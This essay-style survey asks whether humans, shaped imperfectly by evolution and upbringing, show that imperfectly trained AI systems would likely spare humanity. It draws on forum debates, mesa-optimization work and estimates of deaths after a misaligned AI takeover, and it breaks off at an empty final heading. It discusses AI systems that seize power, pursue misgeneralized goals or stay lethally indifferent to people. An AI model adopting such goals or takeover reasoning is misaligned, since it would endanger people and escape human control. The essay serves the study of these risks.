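# Humans as evidence that imperfect optimization processes yield mostly non-omnicidal agents

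## The argument from the human case and its terms

The argument from the human case uses people's goals as evidence about the goals of future AI systems. Natural selection is a crude procedure, and the humans it produced want many things besides passing on their genes, yet very few want humanity dead. AI training is crude in its own way, since engineers cannot write a goal directly into a system and can only score and correct its behaviour until it does well. Some writers infer that such a system might end up with goals its designers never intended and still leave humanity alive, while others see the same history as a warning.

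### How goals come apart from the process that shaped them

An optimization process repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure. Natural selection is one example. When soot blackened the trees around Manchester, birds found pale moths more easily than dark ones, so more dark moths lived to breed, and over generations the local moth population darkened. Training a neural network is another example. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. A training program feeds it examples, scores the outputs, and nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score, often repeating these steps millions of times.

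The shaping objective is the measure by which an optimization process shapes an agent. For natural selection, it is inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effect on the reproduction of relatives. For a neural network, it is the score the engineers chose.

Neither procedure has to produce something that pursues the measure it was optimized for. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but pursues nothing itself. Some products of optimization do search through possible plans and choose among them by a standard of their own. That standard need only have agreed with the original objective in the circumstances where the optimization took place.

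Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example from nature. Brains make plans and choose among them by standards that mostly ignore how common anyone's genes become, which is how people come to decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. An existence proof shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it does or how much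 harm it causes.

The word "misaligned" is of little use without a stated standard. A goal can be misaligned with evolution's objective, a designer's intention or human welfare, and it often meets one of these standards while failing another. A childless nurse, for example, does badly by evolution's objective but very well by human welfare.

### The claim that the argument answers

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* first outlines the case for expecting catastrophe, then looks for flaws in it. According to the outline, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, and the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. One reason given is that useful goals that are not extinction-level bad appear hard to find. The intuition is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more land, energy and matter, that humans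 live on the land and are made of the matter, and that most goals one could write down don't mention people.

People usually cite the human example in support of this view. According to the post *A central AI alignment problem*, humans became able to reason about genetic fitness but did not start eating and mating for its sake. They invented condoms, and they will fight anyone who tries to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. By analogy, an AI system that behaves well while it is weak may not continue to do so once it grows capable.

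The argument from possible goals doesn't account for how AIs get their goals. A goal picked at random from all possible goals would very likely give no weight to people, but AI goals come from training. The proportion of hostile goals among all possible goals is a poor guide to the proportion among those that training produces. To estimate the second proportion, one would like to study a real process that shaped real agents, and humans are the obvious case.

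### The "Pretty Good alignment" post

PavleMiha (2022) accepted the condom story in *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* but called it half the story. The post appeared that July on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment. In the title, "outer" refers to the objective that shapes an agent and "inner" to the agent's own goals.

The missing half has two parts. First, people who could have sex without having children often stop using contraceptives because they want a family, and some go through IVF, which involves no sex at all. Second, people do kind things that have no obvious benefit to their genes, such as adopting children, buying malaria nets for strangers on other continents, and working on wildlife conservation. PavleMiha thinks most people would make a fairly significant sacrifice to help a stranger or keep tigers from going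 extinct. He calls this condition "try-not-to-kill-everything misaligned" and asks how humans came out that way when theories of AI safety seemed to predict something much more ruthless.

PavleMiha suggests several reasons why most humans are not omnicidal, while acknowledging that they are guesses. Human reward may have a ceiling, so that having sixteen descendants feels no better than having three. People may not be driven purely by reward, since most would refuse maximum bliss if it required everyone else's death. Evolution may have hit on an unusually good reward function. People may also not be intelligent enough to conceive of outcomes that they would enjoy as individuals but that would be horrific for humanity as a whole. Or lineages with worse goals may have died out, which would make the surviving humans a biased sample.

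The post also contains most of the objections to its own argument. A human who finds human values nice is hardly an independent judge. No intelligent agent so far has been able to kill everything, and a few of those who were able to do great damage did kill a large percentage of the world's population. PavleMiha also suspects some circularity, because if humans build an AI that kills everyone, then humans were misaligned all along and the result was only delayed.

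One commenter objected to the bliss question, I think rightly by any ordinary standard of evidence, because anyone who would take the bliss has every reason to deny it, and people easily deceive themselves about a choice they will never face. This matters because the bliss question is the closest the post comes to evidence about lethal choices, and the answer is PavleMiha's estimate of what other people would say, not a survey result.

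In replies under the post, PavleMiha explained that the capital letters in "Pretty Good" were meant to concede that humans do not maximize their reproduction. PavleMiha would call alignment properly bad if humans had no children at all, or destroyed the planet and the human race with it, but admitted that this criterion is vague. PavleMiha liked the moderation with which people serve the objective that shaped them somewhat and then stop. The AI equivalent would be a paperclip-making machine that makes a few million paperclips and then gets distracted by YouTube. PavleMiha doubted that very smart agents are generally this moderate, and that anyone knows how to build one that is.

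This discussion mixes two standards. Wanting children bears on how far humans are misaligned with evolution's objective, which is itself disputed, while buying malaria nets bears on human welfare. A man who spent a stolen fortune on surrogate mothers would come close to meeting the first standard but might be dangerous to other people, which is what matters for the second. Only the second standard bears directly on whether AI systems would spare humanity.

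### The argument in four premises

Stated with its parts separated, the argument is this.

1. Evolution and upbringing shape the goals of people imperfectly.
2. The people who result are rarely omnicidal or lethally indifferent.
3. This case is informative about what other imperfect optimization processes produce.
4. The training of AI systems is relevantly similar to the processes that shaped people.

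If all four premises hold, an AI system with imperfectly shaped goals is less likely to be lethal to humanity than a survey of possible goals would suggest. How much less likely depends on how strongly one holds the third and fourth premises. It does not follow that the system would do what its designers intended, or that it would leave people in charge of anything.

The argument depends on its first premise, even though that premise looks like a concession. If evolution had fitted human goals closely to inclusive fitness, people would be an example of successful shaping and would tell us little about what happens when shaping goes wrong. The premise includes upbringing alongside evolution because genes supply only innate drives, the inborn rewards and aversions from which a person's learned goals develop. The third premise raises the question of how much we can infer from a single species.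 The fourth has to account for the fact that AI training has several stages, some of which resemble a childhood more than others.

The second premise contains two different claims, and it is easy to establish the cheap one and then lean on the other.

### Omnicidal, indifferent and slightly kind agents

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They first sort such events by whether anyone intended to kill. The argument from the human case is about agents, so it needs terms for what an agent wants.

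An omnicidal agent wants all humans dead as an end in itself. A lethally indifferent agent gives human survival no weight, so it would kill everyone for a slight gain towards some other goal. Kindness, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word, is the weight an agent gives to what weaker agents want, measured by the share of its resources it would spend on them.

Suppose keeping humans alive takes a share *c* of all the resources an agent could ever use, and the agent would give up at most a share *k* for that purpose. When nothing else is at stake, the agent keeps humans alive if *k* is greater than *c*. For an omnicidal agent, *k* is negative, because it would give up resources to have humans dead. For a lethally indifferent agent, *k* is zero, so it won't keep humans alive if doing so uses any resources. For a slightly kind agent, *k* is small and positive, so whether it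 keeps humans alive depends on how small *c* is.

The two available guesses at *c* are both tiny. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, keeping humans physically alive would delay the systems' industrial expansion by probably less than a month and lose them well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A commenter on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates the gain from killing everyone at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Both figures rest on little more than informed guesses about space industry.

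Kindness in this sense means a share of its resources that the agent would actually spend, not just a mild preference. Someone may prefer, other things equal, that a wasp live, and still swat it every time because they always care more about a quiet kitchen. An AI system might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but value one extra galaxy more. Its *k* would then be too low to help anyone. Humans might also survive without getting what they want. Redwood Research notes that a system very slightly motivated to preserve humans might boil the oceans and keep the remaining humans in a shelter.

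Four cases test whether these terms sort agents sensibly.

Under the strict definition, a doomsday cultist who releases a plague meant to kill everyone is omnicidal if he values an Earth without people for its own sake. He is not omnicidal if he wants the deaths only because he believes the plague will deliver all souls to paradise, since he would stop if he lost that belief. This makes omnicidal agents rarer than one might infer from the history of apocalyptic sects. Critch and Tsimerman, who go by the intent to kill, would count a successful plague as intentional omnicide in either case.

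A genocidal ruler who spares his own people is harder to classify. He is not omnicidal, nor quite lethally indifferent to humanity, because he would give up a great deal to keep some humans alive. It would still be absurd to count him in favour of the second premise, because he gives no weight to people outside a boundary he has drawn. An AI system with his character might be devoted to other AI systems and give no weight to humans, so the kindness relevant here is kindness towards those outside the boundary.

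A developer clears a forest where people are living, though he bears them no malice. Whether he is lethally indifferent depends on how much he would have paid to spare them, which the clearing alone doesn't show. If he would have refused to spend even one dollar on rerouting the road, his *k* towards the inhabitants is zero. If he would have paid for a detour but found this one too expensive, he has some kindness, but not enough to change his decision. It is just as easy to mistake restraint for kindness. A developer who goes round the forest because he fears the police may have no kindness at all, and the same doubt applies to most people's restraint, since most people live within reach of some police.

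A machine that wants only paperclips is the pure case of lethal indifference. It has nothing against people, but its *k* is always exactly zero. It will keep them fed while it needs them to run the power stations, which an observer might well mistake for kindness, and it will use their atoms once it no longer needs their labour.

### Why the argument needs the stronger claim

The weaker version of the second premise is that few humans are omnicidal, which hardly anyone would dispute. Some groups do welcome human extinction, but they are small. Critch and Tsimerman cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, which, as its name indicates, wants extinction to be voluntary. The stronger version is that few humans are lethally indifferent. The argument needs this version because an AI system could kill everyone without wanting to.

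Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which most people starve, although no one adopts the goal of killing humanity. Robots gradually become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and pollution that harms only humans goes unchecked. A proof that AI systems will not hate people would not rule out this scenario.

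Redwood Research gives rough numbers for the two routes, assuming misaligned AI systems have already taken over. An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, contributes about a 4% chance of human extinction. Industrial expansion by systems that do not care enough to spare people contributes about 15%. Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so there is little reason to trust the exact figures. Their ordering is more believable, since indifference requires no explanation of why a machine would single out humans for harm.

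The same notes describe another problem that the stronger premise does not solve. An AI system might kill large numbers of people because doing so helps it seize or keep power. Sparing them could then require a sacrifice far greater than a billionth, and a tiny amount of kindness would not stop it. Greenblatt supposes that sparing people would have to be among the system's main priorities to make much difference.

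Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that the system would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, but this figure includes cases where other powerful parties, such as alien civilizations, would reward it for doing so. A commenter under the notes put the total at no more than 10 to 15%, and gave only about 1% to concern for humans that the system picked up in training. The commenter argued that such concern requires many things to go very right, and that if they had, the system would not have taken over.

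Nobody was trying to make people kind, yet many are. If imperfect optimization commonly produces a little kindness as a by-product, an AI system could have some even after training that went rather badly, and the commenter's 1% figure is much too low. But the figure may be about right if human kindness came from causes that AI training lacks.

The evidence that ordinary people care enough about strangers to spare them is better than one might expect, mostly because so little concern is needed. Someone who earns two million dollars in a lifetime and once gives five dollars towards malaria nets has spent one part in 400,000 of his income on strangers who could do nothing for him. That share is 2,500 times the billionth that Greenblatt treats as an upper estimate of what sparing humanity would require. The comparison assumes that the giver would still devote the same share to others if he owned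 everything and they were helpless, and no one has observed a person in that position. The essay *imitation learning is probably existentially safe* grants that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, but holds that very few would accept human extinction if they did.

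## Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

The first premise is that evolution and upbringing shape people's goals imperfectly. By the usual standard, evolution would have shaped them perfectly if people lived as though only inclusive fitness mattered, and they plainly don't. Writers still disagree about whether this makes people misaligned with evolution, partly because some look at what people want and others at how many people there are.

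### What inclusive fitness counts

An organism's inclusive fitness has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the number of offspring it has, leaving out any that it owes to help from others. The indirect part is the number of extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with each one discounted by relatedness. Relatedness, written *r*, is roughly the share of genes that two relatives have in common by descent: 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. For an organism with *a* offspring of its own, whose help gives its relatives *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on extra offspring, the total is

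*a* + *r*₁*b*₁ + *r*₂*b*₂ + …

Suppose a woman raises two children without help and pays for the fertility treatment that gives her brother two more. Her inclusive fitness is 2 + (1/2 × 2) = 3. The two children from the treatment don't count toward her brother's inclusive fitness, because they would then be counted twice.

An organism's number of offspring means little until it is compared with the number others leave. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* uses a textbook example in which two gene variants start out equally common. Carriers of one leave three offspring each, and carriers of the other leave four. Both variants multiply, but after seven generations the second makes up almost 90% of the population.

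Natural selection has no goal. It consists only of some variants leaving more copies than others. "Evolution's goal" is a figure of speech for the measure that predicts which variants will spread. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection. The basic theory of evolution therefore doesn't need the word "fitness".

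### The case for misalignment

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, imagines agents that care only about inclusive fitness. They would not bother having sex with birth control, and they would give up candy as soon as it hindered reproduction. People are not like this, and the standard evidence is their use of contraception.

Contraception is weaker evidence that humans are misaligned with evolution than it looks. Sotala points out that people could always limit their families through infanticide or neglect, and that family size has long depended on how useful children are. Foragers have fewer children than farmers because children are a burden when foraging but an asset on a farm. Having fewer children can also increase fitness. A commenter under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observed that in the distant past, a couple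 who had fifteen children, eight of whom survived, might have raised eight half-starved people who never found mates. Modern couples who stop at two children may be limiting their families as their ancestors did, but with gentler methods.

Nate Soares, who told the condom story in *A central AI alignment problem*, proposes a more direct test, which is to ask what people would give up for fitness. He would not let a surgeon replace his enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that served survival and reproduction better, and he expects others to refuse even if the surgeon made up for any loss in their appeal to mates. He then imagines an offer to kill you now and turn your atoms into whatever would spread your genes most effectively, which would be close to the best possible offer for an agent that cared only about fitness.

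Fear of death does not explain the refusal in Soares's case, since he says he would gladly die to make room for something that used his atoms to pursue his own considered values as well as possible. He adds that he would expect such a thing to bring him back before long, which slightly weakens the comparison. The offer to be replaced by a gene-copying machine is still a better test than PavleMiha's bliss question, because hardly anyone has a reason to hide a wish to accept it.

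Another comment under PavleMiha's post uses a real opportunity, sperm donation, instead of an imagined offer. With little effort beyond travel, a man can father hundreds of children through a British clinic or by advertising on Facebook. Most men have one or two children, if any, so the commenter estimates that they forgo a gain of more than 10,000%. The commenter compares this with lactase persistence, the genetic trait that lets adults digest milk. Its spread is among the strongest cases of selection ever found in humans, and its advantage was about 5%. By the commenter's estimate, some 99.999% of men turn down a gain about two thousand times as large.

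The commenter adds that recruiting a brother or father as a donor would be worth over 5,000%, and a cousin over 2,500%. The brother's figure follows from an *r* of 1/2, but a first cousin's *r* of 1/8 gives only 1,250%. More seriously, the 5% is an average over everyone who carried the milk-digesting variants, while the 10,000% is available to one man only while few others want it. If all men volunteered, they would soon run out of women who wanted a donor, and the average man would gain nothing.

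That limit is far off, however. The commenter notes that Britain is short of donors, and the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that sperm banks pay donors rather than charge them. It adds that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

Men have no instinct to donate at sperm clinics because their ancestors had no clinics. This explains the misalignment but doesn't remove it, since a man who understood fitness and wanted it would not need a special instinct to donate, just as he doesn't need one to use a bank. PavleMiha conceded the point, calling men's indifference to donation a case of misalignment caused by a mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions.

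### The case for success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans' alignment with evolution should be measured by the number of copies of their genes, not by individual motives. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell argues that if evolving brains that could reason for themselves had been a disaster for the genes, humans should have stopped breeding and died out, and archaeologists might have found the ruins of other intelligent species that had done the same. Instead, the human population exploded. He compares this to an AI transition that goes as well as anyone has dared to hope.

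In the comments, a writer called TekhneMakre objected to Cannell's measure of success because selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency in a population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of A slightly lowers reproduction throughout the species. A will spread until everyone has it, even if the species dwindles towards extinction. A gene B with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would be the more successful gene by Cannell's count.

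Something like gene A exists in nature. Sotala's textbook describes a population of bushes in which a few evolve trunks. The taller plants shade their neighbours and take their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and grow wood with energy that the bushes put into fruit, so each tree leaves fewer offspring than a bush did.

Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at the body's expense. TekhneMakre replied that the great majority of the selection that shaped humans took place among members of the same population. TekhneMakre has the stronger argument on this point, as the example of the trees suggests. Cannell also argued that the choice of measure hardly matters, since humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. But relative frequency can't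 measure the success of a whole species, because the variants in the human gene pool add up to 100% of it whether there are ten thousand people or eight billion.

Measuring success by totals also has problems. tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution produced all of life, and that by some ways of counting, more of life consists of bacteria or trees than of humans. One of Cannell's defenders proposed total body mass as the measure, but immediately conceded that cattle beat humans on it because people breed them for food. The number of cattle depends on what farmers want and would be the same if the cattle had different desires. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an organism's own goals match the measure.

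In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue between TekhneMakre and Cannell, TekhneMakre argues that people invented technology for their own reasons and that more copies of their DNA were a temporary side effect. Cannell objects that the word "temporary" is circular because it assumes the catastrophe in dispute, and he wants to update on history alone. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are already part of history.

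Cannell also says that individual failures are irrelevant, since only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce in many species. He is right about the species' score, but the reason individuals fail matters when the question is what their goals are. A male elephant seal that loses every fight was still trying to mate, while a man who has never thought about donating sperm was not trying to pass on as many copies of his genes as possible.

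Cannell gives examples of people who do pursue fitness. Some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and a few have committed felonies to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts that such men mostly count as pursuing fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare.

### Wanting children

Far more people want children than want to spread their genes. Besides the desire for sex, Sotala lists a desire to have children for its own sake and a desire to protect children, including other people's. Sex alone was not enough to pass on genes, because babies nobody looked after died. On his account, evolution gave people several competing desires, and those who stay childless are acting on other desires it gave them.

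How close wanting a family comes to wanting genetic fitness depends on what counts as a gene. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, makes the person immune to all illness, and leaves their personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually accept it for their children. They conclude that people like having families and do not care about propagating DNA.

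*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that selection favours the spread of heritable traits, not of DNA molecules. An animal could carry a few extra copies of the genome in every cell with almost no disadvantage, yet animals don't make them, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei. A parent who hopes for grandchildren who take after the family wants something very like the spread of heritable traits. By this standard, most people are somewhat aligned with the propagation of their genes.

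The reply is right about the molecule, but it only partly answers the treatment example. If the new machinery copied each family's traits and passed them on, little would change in evolutionary terms, but if it gave every child the same improved design, the parents' own variants would vanish from the population. The supplement leaves open which of these would happen and how many parents would mind. PavleMiha suspects that most would refuse a set of genes unrelated to their own, since many people already object to minor genetic engineering, though nobody has been able to offer parents that choice.

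A commenter under Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, but acknowledged that many developed countries had fallen below that level. The commenter gave no source, and the figure is about three years old. The supplement says that birth rates are falling but gives no numbers.

On their own, such figures are limited evidence about people's goals. A couple may have one child because they want only one, or because they wanted three and could not afford a larger flat. Only the first case is evidence that the desire for children is weak.

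Low fertility may also correct itself. The commenter expects groups with more children to make up most of the future population, and Cannell similarly argues that genes for consciously trying to have children would spread if other mechanisms failed too often. A critic in the same thread agreed that this would happen within a few handfuls of generations if nothing else changed. But culture changes much faster than that, and the critic thought no community was immune to the habits that lower fertility elsewhere.

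A comment under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is roughly right that people produce babies at a rate far better than chance and far worse than the optimum. Whether that counts as alignment is a matter of interpretation. The rate is consistent with people wanting children, but it fits poorly with the idea that they want as many descendants as possible.

### Fitness as a measure rather than a target

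Sotala would dissolve the question with a thought experiment about breeding 100 moths for light colour. A light variant makes up 60% of the relevant genes and a dark variant the rest. The breeder breeds from every moth that looks light enough, which means all those with two light variants, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. In the next generation, the light variant's share rises to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred sex cells, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5.

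The breeder was selecting moths for lightness. The numbers 45 and 32.5 were calculated afterwards and measure how strongly the breeder favoured one variant over the other, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. Sotala notes that the equations stay the same when birds do the selecting, and infers that natural selection doesn't optimize for fitness either. It favours particular traits, and which ones it favours depends on the circumstances. For example, some bacteria gain by making a toxin together with its antidote. Once every rival is immune, they gain by dropping the toxin and then the antidote, until making the toxin becomes advantageous again.

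The comparison between the breeder and the birds is weaker than the equations suggest. A breeder can decide to favour dark moths, and fitness will then depend on that decision, but no one decided which moths would be favoured around Manchester, where pale colour returned once the air cleared. Survival and reproduction explain both that change and the earlier spread of dark colour, while a list of favoured colours only records them. Sotala is right that evolution does not aim at fitness, but fitness is still the best general description of what the favoured traits had in common.

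In the comments on the same post, Sotala separates two claims that he thinks writers often conflate. He accepts that a drive will persist after its effects have changed, even if it no longer does the good it once did. He rejects the claim that human goals have changed beyond recognition. Early people never eradicated a disease, but someone who told them about a powerful magic that ended smallpox would not have had to explain why anyone wanted it. His critic thinks the first, more modest claim is enough to support the worry about AI, because abstract drives such as curiosity can produce entirely new actions when circumstances change.

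By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had also stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution's values, since evolution has none. Natural selection has no preferences about the future of the world, just as a search for faster chip layouts has none. TekhneMakre still held that a process can select hard for one thing and produce an agent that tries to achieve another, and called this "selection-misalignment". Humans fit this description whether or not evolution had a goal, and so does the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' maze that heads for red objects.

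### What each reading does to the argument

If Cannell is right that humans are aligned with fitness in the sense that matters, the first premise fails, and humans are not evidence of how mild misalignment tends to be. An optimist could still argue from the human case, as Cannell does, that AI training will probably succeed too. But then human survival depends on engineers choosing an objective that includes it and successfully training the AI to pursue that objective. The argument gives no reason to think that a system whose training went wrong would be safe.

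If people are misaligned with fitness, they are the kind of example the argument needs. But a childless nurse and a man who forgoes children to build a private army have both departed from fitness, so something else must explain why so many people are more like the nurse. Possible causes include a decent childhood and selection for helping relatives. The argument applies to AI systems only to the extent that a similar cause operates in their training.

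This reading also explains how the same facts support opposite lessons. The supplement compares an AI's concern for kindness to humans' concern for fitness, and predicts that future systems will pursue something that resembles kindness but misses its point, much as people have sex with birth control. The argument from the human case compares how an AI would treat people to how people treat one another, and doesn't require the AI to keep the objective it was trained on. The supplement's comparison is more relevant to a system trained to be kind, and the human case to one trained for something else, such as winning contracts, that may have picked up some kindness along the way.

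If fitness is not evolution's target, whether humans were optimized "imperfectly" has to be judged by another standard. Sotala uses the traits that selection actually favoured, such as caring for one's children. People do well by that standard, so they would count as another case of successful optimization. Any kindness that selection favoured would then be part of that success rather than a lucky by-product of failure.

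TekhneMakre's standard suits the first premise better. The only test is whether the agent wants what the process selected for, and the men who ignore sperm banks are good evidence that humans do not. Upbringing would need yet another standard, because parents and teachers, unlike natural selection, have intentions for the child.

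## How upbringing shapes human goals

Parents usually have some idea of the adult they want their child to become, and the child often turns out differently. A couple who hope for a devout doctor may raise an atheist who repairs guitars. By their own standard they failed, but their son probably loves his family and would be horrified to hurt a stranger. The argument from the human case works only if failures like this one are common. Whether they are evidence about AI depends on how people come to have goals.

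### From innate drives to particular goals

Genes build a brain with innate drives and a learning system, rather than listing the things a person will care about. The learning system predicts what will happen next and strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to reward. The drives have to be fairly crude, because selection can only tune them to things that were around for long enough. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to sugar on the tongue, and perhaps one that reacts to a smiling face, but not one that recognizes a particular grandmother.

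A girl might come to care about her grandmother in stages. As a baby, she likes being held and fed, whoever does it. She learns to tell faces and voices apart mostly by predicting what she will see and hear, which requires no reward. Once she can recognize her grandmother, the pleasure of being held strengthens her habit of reaching for her grandmother in particular. Later she learns what makes her grandmother laugh, and her parents praise her for sharing a biscuit and scold her for hiding her grandmother's glasses. At thirty, she crosses the country to sit beside her grandmother, who no longer knows her. The visit brings none of the rewards that first drew her to her grandmother, yet she would refuse a pill that made her feel fine about staying at home.

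Neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward system directly, and some could probably arrange it for themselves, but they don't. This suggests that reward shapes what people want without being the thing they want. The evidence is only moderate, because brain surgery is frightening enough to deter even someone who wanted nothing but reward.

Children also learn by imitation. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI systems might acquire goals, thinks that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they mostly copy people they regard as high-status. A boy whose father lectures him about smoking may therefore still start if he admires an older cousin who smokes. Parents control some of the rewards and punishments, but they don't choose the child's drives or the people the child will admire.

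### Turner and Pope's proposal

In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that the process that shapes human goals deserves much more study than it gets. They complain that researchers invent detailed solutions with little reason to think they are considering the right kinds of solution. One standard problem was to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and the proposed solutions involved idealized machines that no one could build. Some people already want diamonds, so a real process must produce that desire, whereas a speculative design may never produce it.

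The same reasoning applies to caring about other people. Turner and Pope imagine an alien who says its species solved the alignment problem by training protein computers with fairly crude rewards. The alien has forgotten the details but leaves behind a few billion of the computers, some of which have human values. Turner and Pope think many researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how those computers got their values.

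They want an explanation of how the brain turns a baby's crude rewards into concern for a grandmother. "People are kind because selection favoured kindness" explains why such a brain exists, but not how it does this. Someone in the discussion remarked that the Wright brothers studied birds but did not have to re-evolve them. If engineers understood how a human childhood produces kindness, they could try to reproduce the important parts without repeating the evolutionary history.

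Turner and Pope's side cites people born blind as evidence that the process is robust. Some of the innate circuits that reward social contact presumably respond to sights such as faces, and these never get their usual input in someone born blind. Yet blind people do not seem to care less about others. This is an everyday observation, offered without measurements, but it is hard to doubt. However, a blind baby still hears voices and enjoys being held, so the example suggests only that there are several routes to caring about people and that a child can lose one and still come to care. We can't infer from it what would happen to a child who had none of these routes.

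Critics in the comments were unimpressed for a different reason. One compared the post's title to the claim that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy, which is true but of little use until someone can tap it. Another said they had never seen a truly mechanistic explanation of anything in human psychology. Turner replied with an outline in which particular reward circuits and childhood experiences produce habits of kindness, but he used letters for most of the circuits and experiences and admitted that he could fill in only parts of the outline.

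The post is also weaker support for the argument from the human case than its title suggests. Turner and Pope say they want to understand the process that aligns dogs and people well enough to use it on purpose, rather than to reason that because alignment works well in those cases, it may work for slightly superhuman systems. A reader could agree with them completely and still expect an AI system to be lethally indifferent if its developers had not learned how kindness develops.

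### What twin and adoption studies measure

Until someone can fill in the mechanism, the best available evidence is how the results vary when genes or upbringing vary. Twin studies use the fact that identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins have the same relatedness as other full siblings, 1/2. The usual method, which Byrnes discusses in *Heritability*, is the ACE model. It divides the differences between people into a genetic part *A*, a part *C* due to whatever makes children in the same home alike, and a part *E* due to everything else, including luck and errors of measurement. In its simplest form, the correlations between twins are

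identical twins: *A* + *C*

fraternal twins: ½*A* + *C*

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is half of *A*, so *A* is 0.4, *C* is 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is *E*. Adoption studies offer a different check because adoptive siblings are not genetically related. If they resemble each other, the likely reason is the home they share.

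Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, combined 51 twin and adoption studies. They attributed 32% of the differences in antisocial behaviour to genes whose effects add up and 9% to genes whose effects depend on one another. The environment that siblings share accounted for 16%, and experiences they do not share for 43%. A later adoption study, *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*, cites similar overall figures of about 50% for genes and 20% for the shared environment.

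A commentary on the meta-analysis, *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, argues that these designs have serious flaws and that environmental influences confound them. For example, if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formulas attribute some of the environment's effect to genes and understate the influence of the home. Rhee and Waldman themselves found less family influence in adoption studies that compared parents with their offspring than in studies of twins or adoptive siblings, so the estimated shares depend on the design.

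Even so, there is little sign that ordinary differences between homes have a large effect. A book extract published by Salon (2018) goes further and claims that parents make little systematic difference to their children beyond the genes they pass on, even to altruism and kindness. The only exceptions it lists are religious and political beliefs, where the shared environment accounts for 20% of the variance. Rhee and Waldman's estimate of 16% for antisocial behaviour is almost as large, so it seems that antisocial behaviour should be listed too.

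Upbringing may still matter a great deal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*, heritability estimates how much of the variation in a population is due to genetic influences. It doesn't measure what causes the traits people share. Almost every child needs to hear speech to learn a language, but because almost every child does hear it, hearing speech explains very few of the differences in how well adults talk. Kindness could be similar. Perhaps every child needs someone to look after them to become kind, and nearly all the children in these studies had someone.

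Parents may also affect each child differently. A father who beats one son and spares the other has a large influence on both, but the formulas used in twin studies count the effect as unshared experience because it makes the brothers less alike. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* makes the same general point and adds that parents would still matter even if genes accounted for all the variation in a trait.

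Antisocial behaviour is only a rough guide to a person's goals. Someone may behave well out of fear of the police rather than kindness, as in the example of the developer and the forest, and a man may get into fights because he is fiercely loyal to his friends. Studies of callous and unemotional traits come closer to measuring whether people care about others. According to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, an early study of 7-year-olds put the heritability of these traits at 67%. In a study of 9- and 10-year-olds that measured emotional coldness together with manipulative behaviour, genes accounted for 64% of the variation in boys and 49% in girls, and experiences that siblings don't share accounted for nearly all the rest. Results for young children are more mixed than for adolescents and adults, but growing up in the same house generally doesn't make siblings more alike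 in callousness.

This pattern mildly supports the argument from the human case. Most parents have no theory of how to instil concern for others, and their methods vary a great deal. If children's concern for others depended on their parents using the right method, siblings raised by unusually bad parents should resemble each other more than they do. But the studies only cover the range of homes that researchers managed to recruit, so they don't show what would happen far outside it.

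### Children who began life in institutions

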